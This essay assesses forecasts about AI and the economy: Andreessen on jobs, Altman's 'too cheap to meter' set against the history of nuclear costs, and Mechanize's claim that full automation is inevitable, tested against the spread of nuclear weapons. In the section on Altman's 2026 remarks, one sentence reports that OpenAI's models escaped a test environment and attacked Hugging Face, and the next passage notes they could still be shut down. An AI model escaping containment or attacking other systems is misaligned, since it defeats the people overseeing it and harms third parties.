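Tractors replaced both farmhands and horses. The farmhands, or at least their children, moved to factories and offices to do work that a tractor couldn't do, but there was no such work for the horses. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Human wants kept growing throughout those forty years, but that didn't help the horses, because machines had become a cheaper way to satisfy those wants.

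Past machines left people plenty to do because each could perform only a narrow range of tasks. If AI could do every new job as well as the old ones, the economist Anton Korinek told the *New York Times*, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". It isn't clear how close AI is to this. According to Lichtenberg, expert judges preferred the work of the newest models to that of humans 83% of the time on 220 tasks of a kind that take people about seven hours on average. Yet on larger freelance projects, the best systems matched human work only 2.5% of the time as of March 2026. Developers have released stronger models since then. (Mechanize, a start-up, claims that full automation is inevitable.)

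Andreessen considers what would happen if machines replaced all existing human labour. He thinks productivity would soar, prices would fall almost to zero, and entrepreneurs would hire "as many people and AI as they could" to meet the new demand. If AI then took those jobs too, he thinks the cycle would repeat. But he doesn't explain why entrepreneurs would hire people if AI could do the same work for less.

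Economists have a possible answer in comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 20 contracts or answer 100 customer calls, while a person can draft one contract or answer 20 calls. The AI is better at both. But in the time it takes to answer 20 calls, the AI could draft four contracts, while the person could draft only one in the time they need for the same calls. If there aren't enough computers to do everything, it makes sense to leave some of the calls to people.

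So comparative advantage guarantees that people could still find work, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. The AI can answer those 20 calls in 12 minutes. If an hour of its time costs $10, no employer will pay a person more than $2 an hour for the same work, and when the price of AI falls to $1 an hour, the limit drops to 20 cents. Some jobs, such as priest or live musician, would escape this limit because customers want a human being.

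Low prices would help, but some prices might not fall much. AI can't make more land in central London, for example. Andreessen names housing, education and health care as sectors that resist new technology, and blames government for this. Someone earning 20 cents an hour might be able to afford the best software in the world but not a home.

Andreessen also argues that AI won't concentrate wealth. He says companies make the most money by selling to as many people as possible, so they keep cutting prices until everyone can afford the product. He is right that customers often get most of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. But in those years most customers had wages to spend. Buying a cheap product also doesn't give customers a share in the company that makes it. Tesla, Andreessen's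 main example, made Elon Musk the richest man in the world while bringing out cheaper and cheaper cars.

Unlike horses, people can own shares and vote for taxes and public payments, so in principle everyone could live well on what the machines produce. Whether that happens depends on who owns the machines and what governments do. Two centuries of rising wages are poor evidence about this, because employers still needed people throughout that time.

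## Sam Altman: intelligence "too cheap to meter"

Andreessen expects AI to make most goods cheap, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, expects the same for intelligence itself. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay on his blog, Altman wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". He thinks we have passed the point of no return on the way to superintelligence, but that living through the change will feel manageable because each new wonder soon becomes routine.

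His argument relies on several feedback loops. Researchers use AI to speed up AI research, which gives them better AI. The money people make from AI pays for more data centres, which run more powerful AI. Eventually robots will mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots, chips and data centres. Once machines build the data centres, electricity would be the main remaining cost, so he expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity.

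### What Altman predicts and what he assumes

Altman hedges more about the next two years than about the next decade. He wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that produce novel insights and that 2027 "may" bring robots that do tasks in the real world. But he says flatly that intelligence and energy "are going to become wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He also predicts that technological progress will keep accelerating, that people will still be able to adapt to "almost anything", and that "we'll all get better stuff". Forecasters usually become less certain the further ahead they look, though a long trend can be easier to predict than the date of a particular invention.

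Altman's first condition is good governance, which he puts in brackets. With abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", he writes, "we can theoretically have anything else". He forecasts the abundance but not the good governance, which matters at least as much. Several countries with enormous reserves of oil and gas are miserable places to live because of how their rulers behave.

The other conditions come about three-quarters of the way through the essay, where Altman says there are "serious challenges". He suggests that the best path might be to solve the alignment problem first, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". These steps correspond to the control and distribution premises. Altman treats them as work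 that people still have to do, so his overall forecast is that life could become vastly better if we align AI, share it widely and govern it well.

That is a reasonable claim, and it doesn't imply that a good outcome is inevitable. But he doesn't estimate how likely people are to meet the conditions, or describe what happens if they don't. Soon after listing them, he writes that "most of the path in front of us is now lit". The essay closes with a hope, "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence", but after so many confident predictions it is easy to mistake for another prediction.

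Other people's summaries of the essay gave its conditions even less prominence. *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp*, an article on the technology news site TechRadar, opens by saying Altman has revealed how artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "now inevitable", though he never uses the word "inevitable". The article quotes the alignment step, but under a heading that promises cheap and widely available AGI, and it leaves out good governance. It ends by asking whether Altman is right, but its doubts are about whether AGI will arrive soon, so readers could conclude that arrival was the only uncertain part.

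### Two readings of the essay

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his views but objected to most of them. Altman had written that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways, since people will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz pointed out that people did those things in 1000 BCE too, so Altman was predicting little more than that people will be alive.

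He also objected to the claim that people can adapt to almost anything. People can't adapt to being killed, and adapting won't let them win a competition against something far more capable. History may make people look more adaptable than they are, because the record of successful adaptation comes from the societies that survived. Altman's main example is that people found new jobs after the Industrial Revolution, but as with Andreessen's argument, AI might do the new jobs as well.

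Mowshowitz was most critical of the two-step plan. He thought that telling people to solve alignment was no help without some idea of how to do it, or any acknowledgement that it might be hard. He also thought the steps conflicted. Users who are free to direct their own AI systems will sometimes want things that other people don't, so they can't have much of that freedom if every system acts on what people collectively want. Altman's answer is that society should set "broad bounds", and the sooner it starts discussing them the better, but he doesn't propose any. He also doesn't explain why whoever controls superintelligence would share it.

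Mowshowitz defended Altman on one point. The journalist Matthew Yglesias had wanted Altman to name the new policies that a much richer world could afford. Mowshowitz thought there were good reasons to wait, since anyone who proposes painful trade-offs early invites attack, and a richer society could settle them later with superintelligent advice. But waiting again depends on the control premise, because it works only if people are still alive and in control by then.

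Mowshowitz called the essay "basically wish fulfillment", meaning that Altman describes an attractive world and skims over the difficulties of reaching it. This criticism is slightly different from an accusation of wishful thinking, which would be hard to prove because Altman gives no probabilities to compare with the evidence.

*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid economic growth, gave the forecast a more sympathetic reading. Its writer was inclined to accept the "gentle" part because important technologies have usually taken a long time to get from the laboratory to the market and raise productivity. In June 2025 he saw no sign of a sudden transformation in economic data, business adoption or financial markets. This is a good argument that change may be slow, but it leaves open whether the change will be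 good, since slow change can also go badly, as it did for the hand-loom weavers.

Even this sympathetic reader warned that Altman was "hardly a disinterested observer". He read the essay partly as a reply to Dario Amodei, who had warned of 20% unemployment, and to a poll in which only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. He described the technique: "Make the future feel inevitable rather than threatening, and resistance dissolves." If he is right, the technique could work against Altman's own conditions, because public pressure is one of the things that might make companies spend money on alignment or share control of what they build.

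### Lewis Strauss and the original phrase

Altman borrowed his most famous phrase from a forecast that failed. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". A good can be too cheap to meter without being free. It only has to cost so little to supply that measuring each customer's use isn't worth the trouble, so the supplier charges a flat fee. Strauss compared electricity to water, which many homes then received unmetered. (New York City began to require water meters in the 1980s, to discourage waste.)

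Some defenders of nuclear power say that Strauss meant fusion, which joins light atoms, rather than fission, which splits heavy ones and powers every commercial reactor. They say he couldn't name fusion because the AEC's fusion programme was still secret. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), rejects this defence in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. He found nothing in Strauss's papers to support it, and the speech dealt with fission throughout. When reporters asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors, he repeated the forecast and said the day might be "close at hand". When he finally discussed fusion in public the next year, he called it a very long-range prospect.

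Strauss's forecast was more optimistic than the expert consensus. Earlier in 1954 the AEC had told Congress only that nuclear power might come to cost about as much as conventional power. Wellock quotes the president of an Ohio electricity company who called the phrase "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel is 20% of the bill, for example, free fuel cuts the bill by only 20%, because the customer still pays for the power station, the wires and the staff. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called the idea a "delusion". Strauss himself told the audience that a serious government body shouldn't indulge in predictions and that he was speaking as a private person, but people remembered only the forecast.

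Another qualification disappeared even faster. Just before saying "too cheap to meter", Strauss had passed on an estimate from Lawrence Hafstad, who ran the AEC's reactor development, that industrial atomic power would arrive in 5 to 15 years, "depending on the vigor of the development effort". The *New York Times* reported the estimate the next day without the condition.

### What reactors came to cost

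Engineers had a sensible reason to expect reactors to get cheaper, because manufacturers often improve with practice. A common model of this is

C = C₁ × x^(−b)

where x is the total amount built so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each time x doubles, the cost changes by a factor of 2^(−b). The "learning rate" is the percentage saved with each doubling. One international guideline for new reactor designs assumes a learning rate of 6%, so three doublings would make a reactor about 17% cheaper.

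In the United States, by contrast, nuclear plants became more expensive as more were built. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, studied 107 American plants and estimated a learning rate of −115%. This means costs multiplied by 2.15 with each doubling of capacity, or by about ten after three doublings. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs that American utilities had built in large numbers, and in three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Plants begun after 1970 cost an average of 241% more than estimated, or about 3.4 times as much as planned.

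Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Designers kept changing plans to meet new safety rules, and builders had to redo finished work. But regulation wasn't the only cause. The cost of the building that encloses the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers on recent plants have also been up to thirteen times less productive than the industry expected.

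More recently, two reactors in Georgia cost about $16.5 billion per gigawatt, twice the estimate state regulators relied on when approving construction, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms-control experts. The panel cites an estimate by the financial firm Lazard that the reactors' electricity costs five to six times as much as electricity from gas, solar or onshore wind.

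France had what American builders lacked. One state-owned utility ordered reactors in large batches, kept to a few designs and faced stable regulation. Yet Grubler (2009), in *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000*, found that the cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first and last generations of reactors, after adjusting for inflation. Construction also took longer:

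| Reactor series | Size (megawatts) | Number built | Average construction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 63 months |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 65 months |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 67 months |
| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 78 months |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 90 months |
| N4 | 1,500 | 4 | 126 months |

Construction times hardly changed across the first 34 reactors, which were all the same size and based on a proven American design. They rose when France moved to larger reactors, and most of all with the N4, a new French design. This fits the work of Escobar Rangel and Leveque, who concluded from official French audit figures that larger reactors cost more, but that builders learned from repeating the same type and that costs rose less overall than earlier studies had claimed. Grubler and two co-authors have since argued that the audit figures are too low because they leave out €10 billion of engineering,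 labour and start-up costs.

South Korea is the main exception. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* covers 349 reactors in seven countries and reports that South Korea's costs fell continuously. Two researchers at the institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, wrote it with a colleague. South Korea began by importing large reactors that foreign companies had already developed, and a single company designs, builds, owns and runs its plants. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

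Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the South Korean figures come from the utility itself and that no independent body has audited them. They also object to the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the builders had finished the plant in one night. If a utility borrows $5 billion at 8% and spends it evenly over five years, it owes about $5.9 billion when the plant opens. If construction takes ten years, it owes about $7.2 billion, though the overnight cost is the same. Leaving out interest matters less for South Korea than for most countries, because it has built its reactors fairly quickly.

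Evidence from China gives some support to the more hopeful view. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, found that construction costs there had halved since 2000, which they credit to standard designs and a deliberate effort to build up domestic suppliers. Together, these studies suggest that neither cheap nor expensive reactors were inevitable, though electricity is still metered even where reactors became cheaper. Repeating a proven design with experienced builders seems to help a great deal, and whether a country does that depends on its politics and institutions.

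### Has AI become cheaper?

Altman's forecast about AI prices has started much better than Strauss's did. AI developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, halving about every three months. OpenAI also cut the price of its o3 model by 80% around the time Altman published his essay, as Mowshowitz noted.

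Koomey and colleagues distinguish technologies built on site, such as reactors, from those mass-produced in factories, such as solar panels. Costs have fallen quickly for the second kind, which includes computer chips, although the data centres that house the chips need land, power lines and construction crews. So it would be a mistake to predict that AI will become expensive just because reactors did.

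But a token is an input, like nuclear fuel, and customers want finished work. Suppose someone gives an AI system a task, a person checks the result, and they start again if it is wrong. If each attempt has the same chance s of success, the average cost of a completed task is

(p × n + h) / s

where p is the price per token, n is the number of tokens in each attempt and h is the cost of the check. If the tokens cost $2, the check costs $10 and half the attempts succeed, a completed task costs $24. If the tokens become free, it still costs $20.

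Early chatbots answered a question in a few hundred tokens, while newer systems may use millions as they reason through a long task and correct their mistakes. The price per token can therefore fall while the total bill rises, though the customer may be getting much better or harder work for the money. Researchers disagree about how quickly the cost of a completed task has fallen, partly because estimates depend on which tasks they choose and what they count as success. The price did fall by more than 99%, but for a level of ability that few people would now choose for difficult work.

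Altman says an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand queries would cost about five cents. Individual queries may therefore already be too cheap to meter, and companies do sell chatbots for a flat monthly fee. They meter heavier use because it takes up chips and power that other customers want. If the price of intelligence does settle near the price of electricity, whether large amounts of it are too cheap to meter will depend on the price of electricity, which Strauss predicted wrongly. Altman's prediction therefore also depends on his forecast of abundant energy.

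### What cheap intelligence doesn't guarantee

Even if both forecasts come true, the Ohio executive's point about fuel would still apply, because making one ingredient free helps only as much as that ingredient was limiting progress. If a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test on patients, designing it instantly would get it to the public in eight years instead of ten. AI might also shorten the trials, but researchers can't quickly learn what a drug does to patients over ten years.

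Low prices also make harmful activities profitable. Suppose a swindler earns $50 from one in every 10,000 messages, or half a cent per message on average. The fraud loses money if a convincing message costs one cent to write and send, but makes a profit if the cost falls to a tenth of a cent. The swindler then has good reason to send millions of messages, and the people who receive them have no more time to read them than before.

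A cheap service can still work against its users. Most social media feeds are free, yet Altman himself calls them misaligned AI because they exploit people's short-term impulses at the expense of what they want in the long run. Mowshowitz adds that the feeds are well aligned with the companies that run them, and that everybody knows how to make them serve users better and why the companies don't. If companies haven't fixed a fairly easy case that they understand, there is little reason to assume they will fix harder ones without pressure.

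Good outcomes can also arrive without the cheap input predicted alongside them. In his speech, Strauss predicted not only cheap electricity but also that great famines would become a matter of history and that people would live much longer. He called all this the forecast for "an age of peace". Great famines have become rarer since 1954 and people live longer, even though they still pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour. Peace has been less reliable, and even free electricity wouldn't have given governments much reason to stop fighting.

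### Altman's statements in 2026

By July 2026 Altman had dropped some of his hedges. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reports that he told a podcast "We are now, like, in the singularity" and said superintelligent AI would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". The article doesn't quote any conditions from him, though people often speak more loosely in interviews than in essays. The interview came out shortly after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

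Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity hadn't arrived, because the AI was still pursuing a task that people gave it and OpenAI was able to shut it down. It is hard to say who is right, because Altman's version of the singularity happens "bit by bit" while daily life continues as normal. Any new ability could count as a sign of it, and so could an uneventful year. Because the forecast fits so many possible years, people can't learn much from it about their current situation, and they can't use it to judge whether they will like what happens.

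In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators.

This is consistent with his claim that superintelligence is coming, since people can slow down something they expect to happen anyway. It is much harder to reconcile with the idea that the result will be good whatever people do. Slowing down would delay cures and reduce revenue, among other things, so it makes sense only if going too fast could make the outcome worse. Altman may still think a good outcome very likely, but part of that confidence would have to rest on companies such as his slowing down even when it hurts them.

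## Mechanize: full automation is inevitable and desirable

The founders of Mechanize, an AI start-up, think that slowing down would change very little in the end. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water reaches the valley floor in the end. The founders expect AI to take over virtually all human jobs whatever anyone now decides, and they think we should be glad. Their argument has four steps:

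1. People discover technologies in a roughly fixed order and have little choice about what to invent.
2. Societies can't refuse a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage.
3. AI that replaces workers will be far more competitive than AI that only helps them, so somebody will build it.
4. The benefits of automating every job will probably far exceed the costs, so it is better to do it sooner.

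Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems practise using a computer, coordinating with others and coping with interruptions. In its launch announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, the company put its potential market at about $60 trillion a year, roughly what the world's workers earn. Mechanize's essay ends by advertising software engineering jobs at the company. Luke Drago, the essay's best-known critic, also has a commercial interest, as he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works for one individual user. As with Andreessen and Altman, these interests are a reason to check the arguments.

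### A fixed order of inventions

Some inventions depend on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. Barnett and colleagues call this network of dependence the "tech tree", and they cite simultaneous invention as evidence that nobody designed it. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for almost the same telephone. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discovery, rather than lone discovery, was the normal pattern in science.

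These cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had become a clergyman, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. But Hall and Héroult had read the same chemistry, lived under similar patent laws and hoped to sell to similar customers, so their case provides little evidence about what a different kind of society would have done. These cases also provide no evidence about possible inventions that nobody made, since those leave no record.

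The founders' comparison of Spain with the Aztecs is a better test, because the two civilizations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. When Cortés arrived in 1519, both had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, dyed cotton, monarchs and tax officials. Barnett and his cofounders infer from these similarities that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

They also list the wheel among the technologies that distant civilizations developed independently. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that people in Mesoamerica knew about wheels and put them on children's toys, but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. They had roads, including paved Maya causeways, one of which was more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago doubts this explanation, because people could have pushed carts, and because the Incas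 had llamas but used them as pack animals. European history gives some support to his point about human-powered transport, since Europe had wheels for thousands of years, yet wheelbarrows seem to have become common there only around the thirteenth century, roughly a thousand years after China had them.

The founders can answer that they called civilization's course fixed only "to a first approximation". A cart is less useful on a mountain path without an ox, so people in different conditions made different choices, and Mexico City is full of cars today. Drago objects that nothing could count against this defence, because any missing technology might still turn up later. He is right about forecasts with no date, but the founders have also made a dated prediction that could prove false. Mowshowitz reports that two of them said on Patel's podcast that they didn't expect AI that could do everything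 a remote worker does until 2040 to 2045.

Some critics of determinism go too far in the other direction. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) describes technological change as a matter of choice and conflict in which "nothing is historically necessary". Its example is the household refrigerator, which runs on an electric motor instead of gas because electricity companies influenced what people bought. Barnett and colleagues could accept this and point out that households would have got refrigerators either way.

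But the approximation may leave out what we most want to know. Two futures could contain "roughly the same technologies" and still differ completely in who owns the automated economy and whether people control it. Those differences matter far more than whether refrigerators run on gas or electricity.

### Technologies that people refuse

Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent counterexamples to their second step. Governments have prevented human cloning, and the United States nearly gave up nuclear power. They say that nuclear electricity had good substitutes, such as coal and gas, and that cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage. They think efforts to stop a technology will fail when it has no substitute and pays off quickly. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery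 in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

We can't learn how often controls fail from a list of failed controls. China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries, although foreigners would have profited hugely from it. Almost nobody in the Ottoman Empire printed books in Turkish until the late 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. Both restrictions eventually ended, but only after several lifetimes.

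The founders could reply that secrets spread faster now. That is true of encryption software, which anyone can copy in seconds, and partly true of AI. A thief can copy a finished model, but training a new one takes many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide.

Drago has a more basic objection to the second step. He thinks the founders decide after the fact which technologies offer a "decisive advantage" (his phrase for what they call quick, overwhelming advantages), judging only by whether people developed them. If several governments had raced to clone their best scientists in the 1990s, for example, a determinist could have cited cloning as another technology that nobody could resist.

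The founders have a partial answer, because they called full automation decisive before it happened. Their criteria also make sense, and someone could apply them in advance by asking how much better a technology is than its best substitute and how soon it would bring benefits. But the founders don't set a threshold for either. To test the rule, they would need to set both thresholds and then look at every technology that met them, including any that people rejected.

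Renewable energy is Drago's main example of successful steering. Solar and wind power used to cost far more than fossil fuels, but governments subsidized them, manufacturers got better with practice, and solar and wind now compete on cost. (He puts renewables at close to half of electricity production, which is about right for the world's generating capacity, but they generate about a third of its electricity.) The founders could reply that energy is easy to steer because it has so many substitutes, and that subsidies only sped up a switch that would have happened anyway. But people had to create this substitute for coal, so the lack of a good substitute for full automation today doesn't prove that there will never be one.

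Drago hopes the substitute will be AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them. It could have many more customers than AI that automates whole companies, so its developers might learn faster. Barnett and colleagues think such tools will lose in the long run. For example, a human cleaner has to be in the room to use even the best vacuum cleaner, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The argument is strong for jobs where the customer cares only about the result and the robot is cheap enough. It is weaker where the law requires a person to take responsibility, as when a doctor signs a prescription, though competition would put pressure on those laws too. Drago admits he can't guarantee his alternative will work.

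### How many countries built the bomb?

The founders say that the true test of whether humanity can control technology is its experience with capabilities that nothing else can replace, and their example is nuclear weapons. This example is unusually useful because experts in the early 1960s made predictions about how far these weapons would spread, and many of them reasoned as the founders do.

Yusuf's history of these forecasts, *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), reports that an overwhelming majority of studies from 1949 to 1964 suggested that the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable. In 1960 Denis Healey, who later became Britain's defence secretary, wrote that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. This may already have been false, since two other British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, estimated in 1962 that Canada had been able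 to build a bomb since 1957.

In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within ten years. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. A month later, in *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. After China tested a bomb in 1964, Beaton became much more pessimistic and thought there could be 32 nuclear powers by 1995.

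| Forecast | Nuclear powers expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, for 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| Kennedy, for 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |
| Beaton, for 1995 | 32 | 8 |

The actual numbers include Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and India from its first test in 1974. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, now counts nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

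Only two of McNamara's eight countries, China and Israel, had the bomb ten years later. India and South Africa built it afterwards, and South Africa then dismantled its weapons. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built one. Beaton and Maddox had listed ten countries they expected to be able to make a bomb by 1971, and only three of those have one today. Yusuf concludes that the early forecasters put too much weight on technology and too little on what governments wanted.

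Kennedy's forecast was conditional, so it would be unfair to call it wrong. He said there might be that many nuclear powers "unless we are successful", and he was defending his attempt to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, from the American foreign-policy think tank CSIS, credits such treaties, American promises to defend allies, and tough penalties for countries caught trying to build a bomb with limiting the spread.

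Historians can't be sure how much these efforts achieved, since some governments may never have wanted the bomb much. But either explanation counts against the idea that countries can't refuse a decisive technology, because governments went without a uniquely powerful weapon whether treaties and promises held them back or they had little interest in it.

Many experts still thought the most anyone could do was slow the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Yusuf, a 1975 CIA study suggested trying to "delay and space out" the arrival of new nuclear powers. The founders of Mechanize similarly think that barriers can only delay full automation. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and policymakers shared a view of nuclear history that limited the choices they could imagine.

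The founders still have good replies. The number of nuclear powers has more than doubled since 1963, and South Africa is the only country to have given up nuclear weapons that it built itself. Germany and Japan could do without a bomb partly because the United States promised to protect them with its own, and countries may want their own weapons if they stop trusting such promises. Governments are also becoming more interested in nuclear weapons again. A SIPRI researcher told the German broadcaster DW that Finland and Sweden, which had long supported disarmament, changed their nuclear policies drastically after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and they joined NATO.

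AI may also be harder to refuse than nuclear weapons, because a country saves money in peacetime by not having nuclear weapons but might fall further behind every year if it kept AI out of its offices and factories.

The nuclear record supports the claim that somebody will build a decisive technology and that it will then be very hard to get rid of. It counts against the claim that everyone who can adopt such a technology will. The founders' argument needs both claims, because AI can't take over virtually all jobs unless almost every country lets it. The record also shows that what happens after an invention can depend heavily on people's choices. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that it had 12,187 in January 2026.

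Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who studies how people might gradually lose influence to AI, thinks the founders wrongly treat humanity's inability to act together as permanent. He agrees that humanity isn't well coordinated now, but he thinks its ability to act deliberately on a large scale has been growing, and that a civilization with enough of this ability could choose which technologies to develop. The nuclear treaties show that this ability can grow quite fast. When Kennedy gave his warning, no global treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons existed, and seven years later one was in force.

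The founders could answer that AI will improve faster than institutions do, and that an AI treaty would have to restrain many profitable companies as well as a few governments. This is a serious difficulty, but less so on their own timeline, because the world has longer to prepare if fully capable AI workers don't arrive until the 2040s than if they arrive by 2030.

### Popper on prediction

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that nobody could forecast the course of history in the way the founders attempt. He set out his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

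1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We can't predict by scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we can't predict the future course of history.

The second premise is less obvious than the first. Popper argued that no predictor, whether a person, a machine or a society of scientists, can work out its own future discoveries in advance, because it would then have already made them. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. If a listener asks what a wheel is, the person has to describe one, and in doing so has already invented it.

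This argument weakens Mechanize's case less than it seems to. The founders predict what AI will be able to do without claiming to know how it will work. Someone in 1900 could likewise have predicted transatlantic flight without knowing how to design the aeroplane. Popper also accepted forecasts of what will happen under stated conditions. And his argument concerns what we can know, so the future could be fixed even if nobody could foresee it.

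It is more damaging to the claim that nothing we do now will change the course of civilization much. A trend continues only as long as the conditions behind it do, and new knowledge can change those conditions. Engineers might invent a cheap and reliable way for countries to check that their rivals weren't secretly training powerful AI. Each country could then agree to a limit without having to trust the others, and the competition that supposedly forces everyone to automate would be much weaker. We can't say whether anyone will invent this, but the founders can't rule it out. The qualifier "to a first approximation" doesn't cover this possibility, because such an invention could change the outcome completely.

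### Berlin on responsibility

In his 1953 lecture *Historical Inevitability*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that if vast impersonal forces determined what people do, it would make no more sense to blame a tyrant than to blame an earthquake. He thought that we don't think or speak as if determinism were true, that we would have to change our moral language beyond recognition if we took it seriously, and that some people find it attractive because it excuses them. He didn't claim to have refuted it. The historian E. H. Carr replied that we explain people's actions by their causes every day and still hold them responsible.

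Drago makes a similar accusation when he calls the founders' view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He says their view leaves people blameless for whatever they choose to build. He also asks why a company would need to recruit anyone to bring about something inevitable.

Mechanize's recruiting is consistent with its belief that full automation is inevitable, because people can hasten something that is bound to happen. Barnett and colleagues say they have a real choice between hastening automation and waiting for others to do it. Their claim of inevitability is also about humanity as a whole, so each engineer can still turn down the job. Berlin's argument therefore doesn't show that they deny all responsibility, though it does apply to anyone who treats "somebody else would have done it" as a complete excuse. If Mechanize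 brings full automation forward by a year, its founders can fairly take credit for the patients who get a cure a year sooner, but they are also responsible for the harm that comes from everyone having a year less to prepare.

Believing that a trend is inevitable can also help make it so. MIT Technology Review warned in 1998 that people who think a trend is inescapable won't bother to resist it, which will probably make it inescapable. Suppose 100 engineers have doubts about automating all work, and each would refuse to help if most of the others refused too. If they all read that refusing is pointless, they may all take the job, and the forecast will look correct.

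### Would full automation be good?

Barnett and colleagues spend most of their essay arguing that full automation is inevitable, and only two short paragraphs and a closing line on whether we should want it. They expect great material abundance, medical cures that extend billions of lives, an end to chronic pain, and experiences more joyful than any we have now. They don't estimate the costs or say who would own the machines. They claim that automation is inevitable but not that a good outcome is, writing only that the benefits will "likely" far exceed the costs.

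None of their historical evidence is relevant to this last step. Even if the future of AI is as fixed as they say, it could be terrible. Hall and Héroult would have discovered the same process in 1886 even if aluminium had turned out to be poisonous. The nuclear example, their best case of a technology nobody could stop, helps them even less, because many people wish that technology had never existed.

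In an earlier article, which Drago quotes, Barnett, one of the founders, put the chance that human wages will crash below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He noted that people could still live on investments, public payments or charity, so a crash wouldn't necessarily mean that most would starve. But he warned that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that AI "may well be negative for human welfare" if they did.

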